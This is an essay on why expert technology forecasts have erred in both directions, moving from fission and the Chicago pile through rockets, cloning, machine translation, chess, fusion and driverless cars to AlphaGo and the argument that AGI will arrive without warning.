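At the end of January, however, nobody knew whether those extra neutrons existed. A physicist interviewed for Web of Stories remembered the arithmetic that made the question urgent. If each neutron produced two more, there would be a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn found the neutrons in an afternoon at Columbia University. Fermi, who had also moved to Columbia, confirmed the result with a different experiment, and so did Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris. Early estimates ranged from two to three and a half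 neutrons per fission, and the true average is about two and a half.

Most of the neutrons never cause another fission, so their number does not more than double at every step. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. After n generations, the starting number has been multiplied by k to the power n, so the reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

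A chain reaction in natural uranium can lose neutrons in several ways. Bohr suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of the metal. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting. A reactor therefore needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons down. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, a neutron loses about a sixth of its energy each time it hits a carbon atom. At that rate it needs roughly a hundred collisions to become slow. If the uranium is in separate lumps, most of this slowing happens in the graphite, away from the uranium-238. Impurities also absorb neutrons, and others escape through the surface of the pile, the physicists' name for a stack of uranium and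 graphite.

Each of these losses changes k only slightly, but when k is close to 1, a slight change can determine whether the chain reaction dies out or grows. Slightly purer graphite could make that difference. After a thousand generations, a pile that started with a million neutrons would have about 43 left if k were 0.99, and about 21 billion if k were 1.01.

This threshold helps to explain why nuclear energy surprised people. A pile with k below 1 still multiplies the neutrons from an outside source, by a factor of 1/(1 − k) if none escape. That factor is about 8 when k is 0.87 and 50 when k is 0.98, and it has no limit when k reaches 1. Someone looking only for useful energy would have seen almost none until the threshold and then a great deal, even though measurements of k would have shown steady progress. Airplanes also have a threshold, since they stay on the ground until lift exceeds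 weight, but anyone watching a glider could see how close it was to being met.

### Fermi's ten percent

Fermi's doubts of early 1939 have become as well known in the debate about AI as Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away. Around the beginning of February, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to warn Fermi that a chain reaction might be possible and that they should keep it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means we may die of it. This account rests on Szilard's memory more than twenty years later, as does Richard Rhodes's retelling in his history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*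 (1986).

Yudkowsky says Fermi voiced 90 percent confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. That is equivalent to the ten percent chance of success Fermi gives in Szilard's story, but it makes him sound more dogmatic than he does there. Fermi called the reaction possible and gave a number only when Rabi pressed him. His estimate also covered two uncertain steps, and nobody had yet measured the first, the release of neutrons. Fermi had raised the idea of a chain reaction in Washington a few days earlier, and within weeks he was running his own experiment to look for the neutrons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives the original ten percent.

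Fermi's ten percent was his estimate of the chance that a chain reaction could work at all. He gave no date, so it was not a forecast that the chain reaction was decades away. One success cannot show that the estimate was bad, since things with a ten percent chance sometimes happen. Fermi may also have leaned towards a low number on principle. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

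Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi said about a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but Yudkowsky admits that he did not keep the citation. No source for the remark has turned up, and it does not appear in Szilard's account of his dealings with Fermi in 1939 and 1940 or among the many predictions that Badash and colleagues collected. The remark should not count as evidence until someone finds a source for it.

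Fermi's behaviour is better evidence that he was in no hurry. In the spring of 1939 he, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tested uranium in water and found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. But the water absorbed too many, and Szilard turned to graphite. Fermi spent the summer in Michigan studying cosmic rays. Szilard complained that Fermi had worked out only the case of uranium and carbon mixed evenly, the easiest to calculate but not the most promising. From the end of June 1939 until the following spring, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. Szilard was not a neutral witness to Fermi's lack of urgency, but the gap in the experiments is documented.

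Money was also short. In October 1939 Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, but the company would only sell it. A government committee promised $6,000, which arrived the next spring. An observer who assumed work would continue at this pace could reasonably have concluded that a reactor was a long way off.

### From 0.87 to the Chicago pile

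In spring 1940, Fermi measured how many neutrons the new graphite absorbed. Smyth quotes the conclusion from that spring's experiments, that a chain reaction was "not definitely proven" but "still further from being definitely disproven". By early 1942, when the work moved to the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, most physicists who knew the problem thought a reactor would probably work if they could get pure enough materials. They had to wait nearly nine months for enough of these materials.

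They used the time to measure how close they were. They built small piles, put a source of neutrons at the bottom and recorded how quickly the number of neutrons fell off towards the top. From that rate they could calculate k for an infinitely large pile with the same arrangement. They could therefore find out whether a full-sized reactor would work without building one. Smyth gives these results:

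| Date | Uranium in the test pile | k |
|---|---|---|
| Stock available at end of 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2 to 5 percent impurities | about 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Purer oxide, less than 1 percent impurities | about 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
| Before December 1942 | Metal, as used at the center of the Chicago pile | 1.07 |

Most of this progress came from industrial chemistry. The National Bureau of Standards showed that a single treatment with ether could remove the impurities from uranium, and a chemical works in St. Louis was soon delivering 30 tons of purified oxide a month. Manufacturers also produced graphite that absorbed about 20 percent fewer neutrons than the standard commercial kind. Only a few grams of good uranium metal existed at the end of 1941, but the pile the team built a year later contained about six tons.

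Someone inside the project could have made a good forecast from these figures, which outsiders did not have. A straight line through the first two results would have put k above 1 by about July, the month the test pile passed 1. The physicists also had a theory of why k was rising, which made extrapolation safer. On 1 July, before the test pile result, Arthur Compton, the project's director, predicted that k would reach 1.04 or 1.05 with highly purified materials and the air removed from the pile.

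The team built the full-sized pile in a squash court under the stands of the university's football stadium. It approached the critical point earlier in construction than they had expected, but they had left strips of neutron-absorbing material in place as a precaution. According to *The Atom Bomb Part 1* in Invention & Technology, Fermi was so sure of the outcome on 2 December 1942 that he stopped for lunch before the last step. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) calls the day's work "a quantitative experiment" in which Fermi had planned every step and measurement. The reaction sustained itself that afternoon, less than four years after Fermi had put the odds at ten percent.

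The reaction did not run away, partly because about 1 percent of the neutrons from fission come out late, some by as much as a minute. With k only slightly above 1, this delay gave the operators time to respond. The pile first ran at half a watt, far too little to be useful. Nuclear energy had arrived if the test is a self-sustaining reaction, but not if it is Rutherford's test, a source of power.

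### Bohr's country and Frisch and Peierls's kilograms

A bomb was a harder problem than a reactor. In April 1939 Bohr insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around. But separating enough of it seemed preposterous to him, because the two forms of uranium are chemically the same and their weights differ by just over 1 percent. A hundred kilograms of natural uranium contain only about 700 grams of uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb", he told colleagues at Princeton that month.

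Bohr was nearly right about the effort a bomb would take. The American project cost about two billion dollars and built industrial plants to separate uranium and to make plutonium, a new element that can also fuel a bomb. His mistake was to think the cost would stop anyone from building one. In 1939 he could not have known how much a government at war would spend.

The amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb also turned out to be much smaller than most physicists assumed. In August 1939, Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, drafted by Szilard, which warned of a bomb that might be too heavy for an aircraft and have to travel by ship. That year Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, did not think anyone could make a bomb. In the spring of 1940, Frisch, who was by now in Birmingham, and his colleague Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need a few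 kilograms of pure uranium-235 instead of tons. They also proposed a way to bring the material together without setting it off too early.

Their figure was too low, but even an estimate of tens of kilograms would have made a bomb look more feasible. Separating that much uranium-235 would be an enormous job, but it was no longer absurd to attempt. According to Badash and colleagues, the calculation revived a British effort that was close to being abandoned and encouraged a faltering American one. It relied on an existing discovery, yet it brought the bomb closer more quickly than most experiments did. Few physicists had asked how much uranium-235 they would need, though many had asked whether anyone could separate it. Peierls himself had published on critical mass in 1939, but he was considering ordinary uranium, for which the chance of a chain reaction seemed negligible.

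### Secrecy and the surprise at Farm Hall

For the first few months after the discovery of fission, outsiders could follow almost all of the research. Szilard had tried to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to keep quiet about the neutrons released by fission, but Joliot-Curie's team published their discovery of them in March 1939, and researchers at Columbia then published too. A second French paper, on 22 April, gave an estimate of three and a half neutrons per fission. Within a week, officials in both Britain and Germany were trying to secure uranium. Newspapers, if anything, exaggerated the power of fission. In May, William Laurence of the New York Times wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles wide.

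Physicists adopted secrecy gradually. After Fermi measured the absorption of graphite in spring 1940, Szilard suggested not publishing the value, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, head of the physics department, sided with Szilard. By the middle of that year, physicists in America were keeping such results to themselves. An outsider in 1942 therefore still had only the evidence of 1940, when a chain reaction was unproven and a bomb seemed to need an impractical amount of uranium-235. Outsiders did not know that the multiplication factor k had risen from 0.87 to above 1, or that the Chicago pile existed, which the public did not learn until after Hiroshima.

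Better judgment could have helped outsiders only a little. The disappearance of papers on fission was a clue, but physicists might also have stopped publishing because they had moved on to radar or other war work, as many had. Readers could not tell from the silence whether a project had succeeded, failed or never started. The Wrights' secrecy had made their honest claims look like fraud, but outsiders had no claims about the bomb project to evaluate. Even an expert could have believed that the work had not begun when it was nearly finished, which is the extreme case of Yudkowsky's point about peak knowledge.

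The German physicists were experts of this kind, because they worked on their own country's uranium project but were outsiders to the American one. In July 1945 the Allies interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents, covers the evening of 6 August, when they heard about Hiroshima. "I don't believe a word of the whole thing", said Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist. Hahn said he had not thought it would be possible "for another twenty years". Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, another of the physicists, later said they had all been convinced that nobody could finish a bomb during the war.

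By 1941, Klaus Gottstein writes, Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle but would take many years and was probably beyond the means of both Germany and its enemies. In June 1942 German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that with their resources they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years. The Americans tested and used theirs just over three years later. The Germans had estimated the time required quite well, but they misjudged the Americans because they assumed that nobody would make so large an effort. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask their government for 120,000 men.

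A technical misjudgment probably added to Heisenberg's disbelief. Elsewhere in the recordings he doubted that the Americans could have ten tons of pure uranium-235, which suggests he thought a bomb might need that much. Hahn objected that he had thought only a little was necessary. Frisch and Peierls had reduced the estimate to kilograms five years earlier, but the Germans had not seen their calculation.

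The physicists also had reasons to give a flattering account of their failure. That same night, Weizsäcker said that they had failed because they did not want to succeed, and Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Their first reactions are more trustworthy, because they came before anyone had time to prepare an explanation. They also match what Heisenberg had said about a year before Hiroshima, when an official at the German Foreign Office told him that the Americans had threatened to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden and asked whether such a thing was possible. Heisenberg answered no, "with complete conviction".

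## Forecasts wrong in both directions since 1945

On 3 December 1945, Vannevar Bush told a US Senate committee that a rocket with a range of 3,000 miles was "impossible today and will be impossible for many years". Bush had directed American military research during the war and had seen the atomic bomb go from a doubtful idea to a weapon, so he had more reason than most people to expect surprises. The Soviet Union and the United States both began flying intercontinental missiles in 1957.

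Later experts were just as wrong about space travel and cloning, which arrived sooner than they expected. But in the same decades, expert forecasts for machine translation, a computer chess champion, fusion power and driverless cars were years or decades too early. Any lesson about forecasting has to fit both kinds of error.

### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke explained the late forecasts in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. He called the more common mistake a failure of nerve, which he defined as having all the relevant facts and still not seeing that they "point to an inescapable conclusion" (the chapter appears in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions*, 2017). One of his examples is J. W. Campbell, a Canadian astronomer who calculated in 1941 that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons to carry one pound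 to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful route and a very slow take-off. Rocket pioneers had published better results years before.

The other mistake is a failure of imagination, which Clarke describes in a chapter reprinted as Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). The forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know the chemistry of the stars, and the spectroscope later proved him wrong. Clarke puts Rutherford in the same class because fission was still unknown when Rutherford dismissed atomic power.

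If Clarke is right, the two mistakes need different remedies. Campbell would have avoided his by reasoning better from published work, but Comte could only have allowed that something he had no way of describing might prove him wrong.

### Bush and the 200-ton rocket

Clarke called the American neglect of long-range rockets after 1945 the greatest failure of nerve in history, and he used Bush's testimony as evidence. The arithmetic was certainly available. That May Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had worked out that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90 percent fuel. This follows from the rocket equation:

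final speed = exhaust speed × ln(full weight ÷ empty weight)

A warhead must reach about 5.8 kilometres a second to travel 3,000 miles, and the exhaust of the V-2, Germany's wartime rocket, left at about 2.2. At that exhaust speed, fuel has to make up 93 percent of the rocket's launch weight, even ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. A rocket the size of the V-2, which weighed 14 tons, would have one ton left for its engine, tanks and warhead together. The first atomic bombs weighed about five tons. A 200-ton rocket would have 14 tons left for these, and Clarke says anyone could have worked out that size from the weight of the bomb. That weight was secret, but Bush was in a position to know it.

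According to Clarke, both countries faced the same calculation, but the Soviet Union built the big rocket while the United States almost gave up for five years. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, judges the Americans less harshly, arguing that the limited power of early atomic bombs and the difficulty of the engineering explain most of the delay. Some of Bush's own objections were similar. In a 1949 book he accepted that larger or multistage rockets could fly further, but he called their cost "astronomical" and thought nobody would trust a scarce and expensive bomb to such an inaccurate carrier.

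Hydrogen bombs changed that calculation because they were hundreds of times more powerful and soon much lighter. The US Air Force gave the missile high priority in March 1954, and it flew three years later. Bush's mistake was partly a failure of imagination, since nobody in 1945 knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. But it was also partly a failure of nerve, as the Soviet decision to go ahead with a heavy warhead shows.

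Bush also gave no date, and twelve years is arguably "many years". His advice was worse than his forecast. In Clarke's version of the testimony, he told the senators that "we can leave that out of our thinking", and in 1948, as head of the Pentagon's research board, he advised the defence secretary that long-range missiles would be a waste. A forecaster with that much influence over budgets can help make a pessimistic forecast come true. Schwiebert (1964), in *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, reports that the air force's scientific advisers also thought such missiles were far off. As late as 1950 they laughed a general "out of the room" for urging a stronger programme, because they believed every known material would burn up as the warhead fell back through the atmosphere.

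### What Woolley called bilge

When the astronomer Richard Woolley landed in London in January 1956 to become Astronomer Royal, reporters asked him about interplanetary travel. He replied, "It's utter bilge", according to Time's *Utter Bilge?*, and added that he did not think anybody would ever put up enough money. Watson's *Reaching for the Stars* gives a fuller version, in which Woolley says that spending the same sum on telescopes would teach people much more about the universe. The Spectator columnist Pharos (1956) thought he deserved a medal.

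Woolley had been talking about journeys to other worlds, so the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 did not prove him wrong, although people have told the story that way ever since. In a 2004 letter to Times Higher Education, Mike Dworetsky of University College London pointed out that Woolley knew about the plans to launch small satellites. Dworetsky's version of the remark includes the estimate that going to the Moon "would cost as much as a major war". The estimate was close, since the Apollo programme cost about 25 billion dollars and the United States had spent about 30 billion on the Korean War. Like Bohr, who said a bomb would take the efforts of a whole country, Woolley judged the cost well but wrongly assumed that nobody would pay it.

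Woolley failed to foresee that two governments would compete for prestige. This mistake fits neither of Clarke's classes, because he knew the relevant facts about rockets and no new law of nature had to be discovered. An earlier mistake of his is easier to classify. In 1936 he reviewed a book on rockets for Nature and dismissed its scheme of multistage boosters and satellites as "essentially impracticable", although the main principles were already in print.

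*Going Up*, a review in The Spectator in May 1957, called space travel "practically a fait accompli" and counted the Astronomer Royal among the cranks. Anyone following the published satellite plans had little reason to be surprised when Sputnik launched that October.

### Cloning and the wrong kind of egg

All of an animal's cells descend from one fertilised egg. Biologists had long wondered when a cell's nucleus, which holds its genes, loses the ability to direct the growth of a whole new animal. They could test this by moving a nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. In frogs the method worked well with nuclei from young embryos but badly with nuclei from older ones. In 1981 two researchers claimed to have cloned mice this way, but nobody could repeat the work, and investigators later judged it false.

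McGrath and Solter (1984), in *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, systematically replaced the nuclei of one-cell mouse embryos (fertilised eggs) with nuclei from embryos at successive stages. More than 90 percent of those given nuclei from other one-cell embryos grew into blastocysts, the stage just before an embryo implants in the womb, so the surgery itself did little harm. Nuclei from two-cell embryos could still support some development, but nuclei from four-cell and later embryos could not.

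The experiment was careful, and its result held up. Campbell, Alberio and colleagues report in *Cloning*, a review written eight years after Dolly, that emptied one-cell embryos also gave poor results in pigs and cattle. But McGrath and Solter had tested only one kind of recipient cell in one species, which was too little to support the final sentence of their 1984 paper, quoted by Kind and Schnieke in *Cloning Mammals*: "the cloning of mammals by simple nuclear transfer is biologically impossible".

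Their sentence was already false when Science printed it on 14 December 1984. A few months earlier, the veterinarian Steen Willadsen had produced three live lambs by nuclear transfer, though he did not publish until 1986. He took single cells from eight-cell embryos and fused them with *unfertilised* eggs. Mouse eggs were too fragile for this at the time, but sheep eggs were tougher. Nuclear transfer into unfertilised eggs has since worked in many species, while fertilised eggs work only at a very particular stage.

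Cloning an adult required another change. An egg copies the DNA inside it when it starts to develop, so if the inserted nucleus has already copied its DNA, the embryo ends up with too much. Keith Campbell and Ian Wilmut, at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, solved this by starving the donor cells of growth factors for a few days, which stopped them before the copying stage. In 1995 they produced two lambs from cultured embryo cells. Schnieke, who worked for a biotechnology company nearby, then suggested trying adult cells. Others thought it was too soon and had no money for it, so her company paid. Dolly, cloned from an udder cell of a six-year-old ewe, was born on 5 July 1996.

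The 1984 mistake was close to what Clarke called a failure of imagination, in which the vital fact is still undiscovered, but here Willadsen already knew it and hardly anyone else did. According to Philippidis, in *"Eureka Moment" Helped Researchers Make History 20 Years Ago*, Wilmut changed the direction of his research after hearing in a Dublin bar in 1987 about Willadsen's newer work with calves. Clarke classified mistakes as if everyone in a field knew the same things, so his scheme leaves out forecasters who are wrong because they have not heard about a discovery.

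### Translation and chess within ten years

Researchers were already making forecasts that were too optimistic when Clarke judged too much imagination to be "much rarer than too little". On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and its makers had chosen the sentences to suit it. In IBM's press release, Léon Dostert, the linguist in charge, predicted that machine translation in important fields "may well be an accomplished fact" within five years, perhaps three.

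Adding more words and rules to the demonstration system did not produce a working translator. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained one reason in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". Translating "pen" correctly requires knowing that a box can fit inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen, and no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation, and American funding collapsed.

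Bar-Hillel then made the opposite mistake, claiming that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work out which pen was meant. Programs that learned from huge collections of text made translation a free everyday service by the late 2000s, and today's language models resolve his example easily. So experts got the same technology wrong in both directions within six years.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, were bolder than Dostert. In a 1957 lecture they co-wrote, Simon announced that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", according to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). The printed version of 1958 included a clearly testable forecast that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" (quoted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*).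 They also expected that, within the same ten years, most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to apply words like "think" to machines without defining them, according to Gigerenzer and Goldstein.

The forecast was off by about thirty years. In 1968, the deadline year, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Simon and Newell had put their hopes in heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the promising moves. Deep Blue had plenty of chess knowledge, but it also examined some 200 million positions a second, far more than any machine of the 1950s could.

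Clarke did discuss one such case, that of Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but could not get parts made precisely enough to finish it. Clarke still misjudged the speed of progress himself, saying in a talk around 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001. The first of his three laws is that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, but this would not have helped because it does not cover when it will arrive.

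### Fusion's missing power station

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, which must be extremely hot to overcome their repulsion. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Three years later John Cockcroft, who had helped to split lithium in 1932, announced that a British machine called ZETA was producing neutrons and said he was 90 percent certain that they came from fusion in its hot gas. Within months his colleagues found that the neutrons came from a few particles accelerated by instabilities in the gas.

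Physicists measure progress in fusion by the ratio of the energy a device releases through fusion to the energy that heats its fuel. In 1997 the European machine JET reached about 0.67, producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California passed 1, when lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet of fuel and the pellet released 3.15. If Bhabha meant a net gain by this measure, his forecast was 47 years too early.

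The lasers, however, had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly a hundred times what the pellet released. Later shots have released more than 8 megajoules, still a small fraction of the energy drawn. A power station of this type would also have to fire several times a second for years, make its own tritium fuel, survive constant neutron bombardment and sell electricity at a competitive price. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is not scheduled to run on full fusion fuel until 2039. As of late 2026, no power station runs on fusion.

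A shortage of money accounts for some of the delay in fusion power. In 1976 an American government plan set out five levels of spending, and projected a demonstration reactor by 1990 at the highest level and no reactor at all at the lowest. Spending soon fell below the level needed for any of the plan's dates. The forecasts that people now mock as "always thirty years away" often depended on budgets that never came, although nobody can say whether the money would have been enough.

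### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in one of Google's driverless cars. The driverless car had arrived if arrival means a first demonstration on public roads, but the forecasts of the time were about commercial use. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services by 2021. A month later, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft said he expected driverless cars to provide most of its rides within five years. Neither forecast came true, and Ford closed its project in 2022.

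Mahan's ride could not show that the car was safe. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving would be enough to show this. Car crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet had the same death rate and deaths occurred at random, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−1.09n/100 million). That chance falls to 5 percent at 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars more than twelve years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

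Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a fleet can show a difference in injury crashes after many fewer miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has shown such a difference in its own analyses, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on comparable roads. Driverless taxis now operate routinely in some cities, several years later than Ford and Lyft expected, but a car that can drive itself anywhere is still not on sale.

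### Demonstrations and dependable products

The clearest difference between the forecasts that were too pessimistic and those that were too optimistic is the test the technology had to pass. Any one of Willadsen's lambs was enough to refute McGrath and Solter. Dolly alone proved that an adult mammal could be cloned, although Oxford University Press' *genomic equivalence and cloning* reports that it took 434 eggs and 277 embryos to produce her. A taxi has to work reliably, and one that completed one trip in 277 would be useless. Cloning also looks slow when judged by reliability. In 2005 Campbell and colleagues put the share of cloned embryos that develop to term at 0 to 5 percent, and Scientific American's *20 Years after Dolly the Sheep Led the Way* found that cloning had changed human life less than many people expected.

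A dependable product usually needs many things to work at once. Suppose each missing part has an 80 percent chance of being ready by a certain date. A project missing one part will probably be on time, but one missing ten has only an 11 percent chance if the parts are independent. An enthusiast who looks at each part separately will find them all promising. Products also need customers and often permission. Wilmut's team needed sheep and funding from one company, whereas Waymo has to satisfy regulators every time it expands.

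The intercontinental missile does not fit this pattern. It needed new engines, guidance, a heat shield and a lighter warhead, and it had to work as a weapon, yet it came sooner than Bush expected. Two governments funded work on all the parts at once, as the United States had done with the atomic bomb. Chess is an exception in the other direction. It came later than forecast, even though a single match would have settled the forecast and no regulator had to approve it. Fusion was late even as a laboratory demonstration, which took until 2022.

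It is also much easier to count the missing steps after a technology arrives. In 1954 translation seemed to need only a bigger dictionary. In 1984 cloning seemed to face a biological barrier, but the problem turned out to be the choice of egg. Sometimes one new method removes many obstacles at once, as happened in translation when programs began learning from text, and later in the board game Go.

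The forecasters' positions may have influenced their errors as much as the technology did. Dostert, Simon and Newell, Ford and Lyft were all promoting work they hoped to complete, and optimism helped them attract money and staff. Bush and Woolley were outsiders to rocketry who wanted the money spent on other things. McGrath and Solter don't fit this pattern, and neither does Wilbur Wright, who despaired of his own project. Eight famous cases can't show how common either kind of error is. Measuring that would require a record of forecasts collected before anyone knew the results.

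## Go and the argument that AI will have no fire alarm, 2014 to 2021

In 2014 Rémi Coulom told *Wired* that computers were about a decade away from beating the best human players at the board game Go. He had written Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, beat one of the best players in the world. The day before that match began, Brundage (2016) reviewed Coulom's forecast and several others in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*.

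The following year Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which also cites Wilbur Wright and Fermi. He argued that most people will keep thinking AGI is far away until it arrives, and that no earlier event will make everyone agree it is close. Computer Go is a good test of the first claim because people had measured the strength of Go programs for decades.

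### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Chess programs search through possible moves and score the positions they reach. That method failed in Go, partly because there are too many sequences of moves to search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives a chess game as about 80 moves with 35 choices each, and a Go game as about 150 moves with 250 choices each. At those figures, the number of possible games has 124 digits in chess and 360 in Go. Go positions are also harder to score, because a stone's value depends on the stones around it, whereas a chess program can start by counting pieces.

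Around 2005 researchers began to choose moves by playing out random games instead of scoring positions. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who helped to build the Go program Fuego, explain that such a program plays random legal moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends, and does this thousands of times. If one move leads to a win in 73 percent of the random games and another in 54 percent, the first is probably better. The program then plays more of its random games from the promising moves and the replies to them, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. In 2009 Fuego used it to beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small board of 9 by 9 lines.

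Amateur Go players rise through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then through the dan grades from 1 dan upwards. A weaker player can take free moves at the start, called handicap stones, which are worth roughly one grade each. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, uses these rules to put public games between people and leading programs on one scale. At the end of 1997 the best program, Handtalk, took eleven handicap stones against three trainee professionals and beat two of them, which put it at about 6 kyu. Wei's *Notch one more for computers* reports that in March 2013 Crazy Stone took four handicap stones and beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion. By computer-go.info's conversions, it was playing at about 5½ dan, while the best professionals were at about 9 dan.

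A straight line through those two results reaches the level of the best professionals in about 2018. This estimate is crude because it relies on four games, and the line hides how uneven progress was. Between about 2000 and 2006, according to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs. Tree search then let programs use the extra power, and they improved quickly for several years. Anyone who extended the recent trend in 2005 would have expected almost no progress. Hiroshi Yamashita extended it in 2011 and concluded that programs would overtake people in 2015, which was off by one year. By 2014 progress had slowed again, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had redone the calculation then.

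Coulom's forecast was therefore pessimistic but not absurd. For the last three and a half grades to take ten years, programs would have had to improve at about half their average rate since 1997, and their progress had recently slowed. Schaeffer and colleagues also noted the slowdown in July 2014 and expected programs to match the best players "eventually". They hoped to achieve this by adding a little knowledge of Go to the random games. They also wrote that machine learning had not yet worked well in general game-playing programs, although it was about to transform Go.

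Other specialists expected faster progress. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Around the same time, according to Alex Champandard, a gathering of experts on AI in games generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort. Their forecast, which was as much about money and staff as about Go, was right. Bohr and Woolley had misjudged funding when they assumed that nobody would pay for a bomb or a trip to the Moon.

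### What AlphaGo added to the trend

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015, although Fan won two of five informal games played with less time per move. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016, when *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) announced it. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a professional of the highest rank, by four games to one. In May 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, it also beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. If the test is beating one of the best players without a handicap, superhuman Go arrived in March 2016, about two years before the date given by the straight line from 1997 and about eight years before Coulom's date.

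AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on 30 million positions from games on an online server to predict a strong player's next move. It was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The second network, the value network, learned to estimate who will win from a position alone, using positions from new games that the improved copy played against itself. During a search, AlphaGo used the policy network to choose which moves to explore and scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly simulated game.

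Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which AlphaGo, on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone even when Crazy Stone started with four free stones. AlphaGo was therefore more than four grades stronger than Crazy Stone, a gain that would have taken about six years at the average pace of improvement since 1997.

Some of that gain came from hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips, while Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. He pointed out that the smallest version of AlphaGo, with one graphics chip, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while a rival team at Facebook had one or two. But hardware does not explain all of the gain, because the policy network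 won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a good tree-search program, without using any search. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11 percent.

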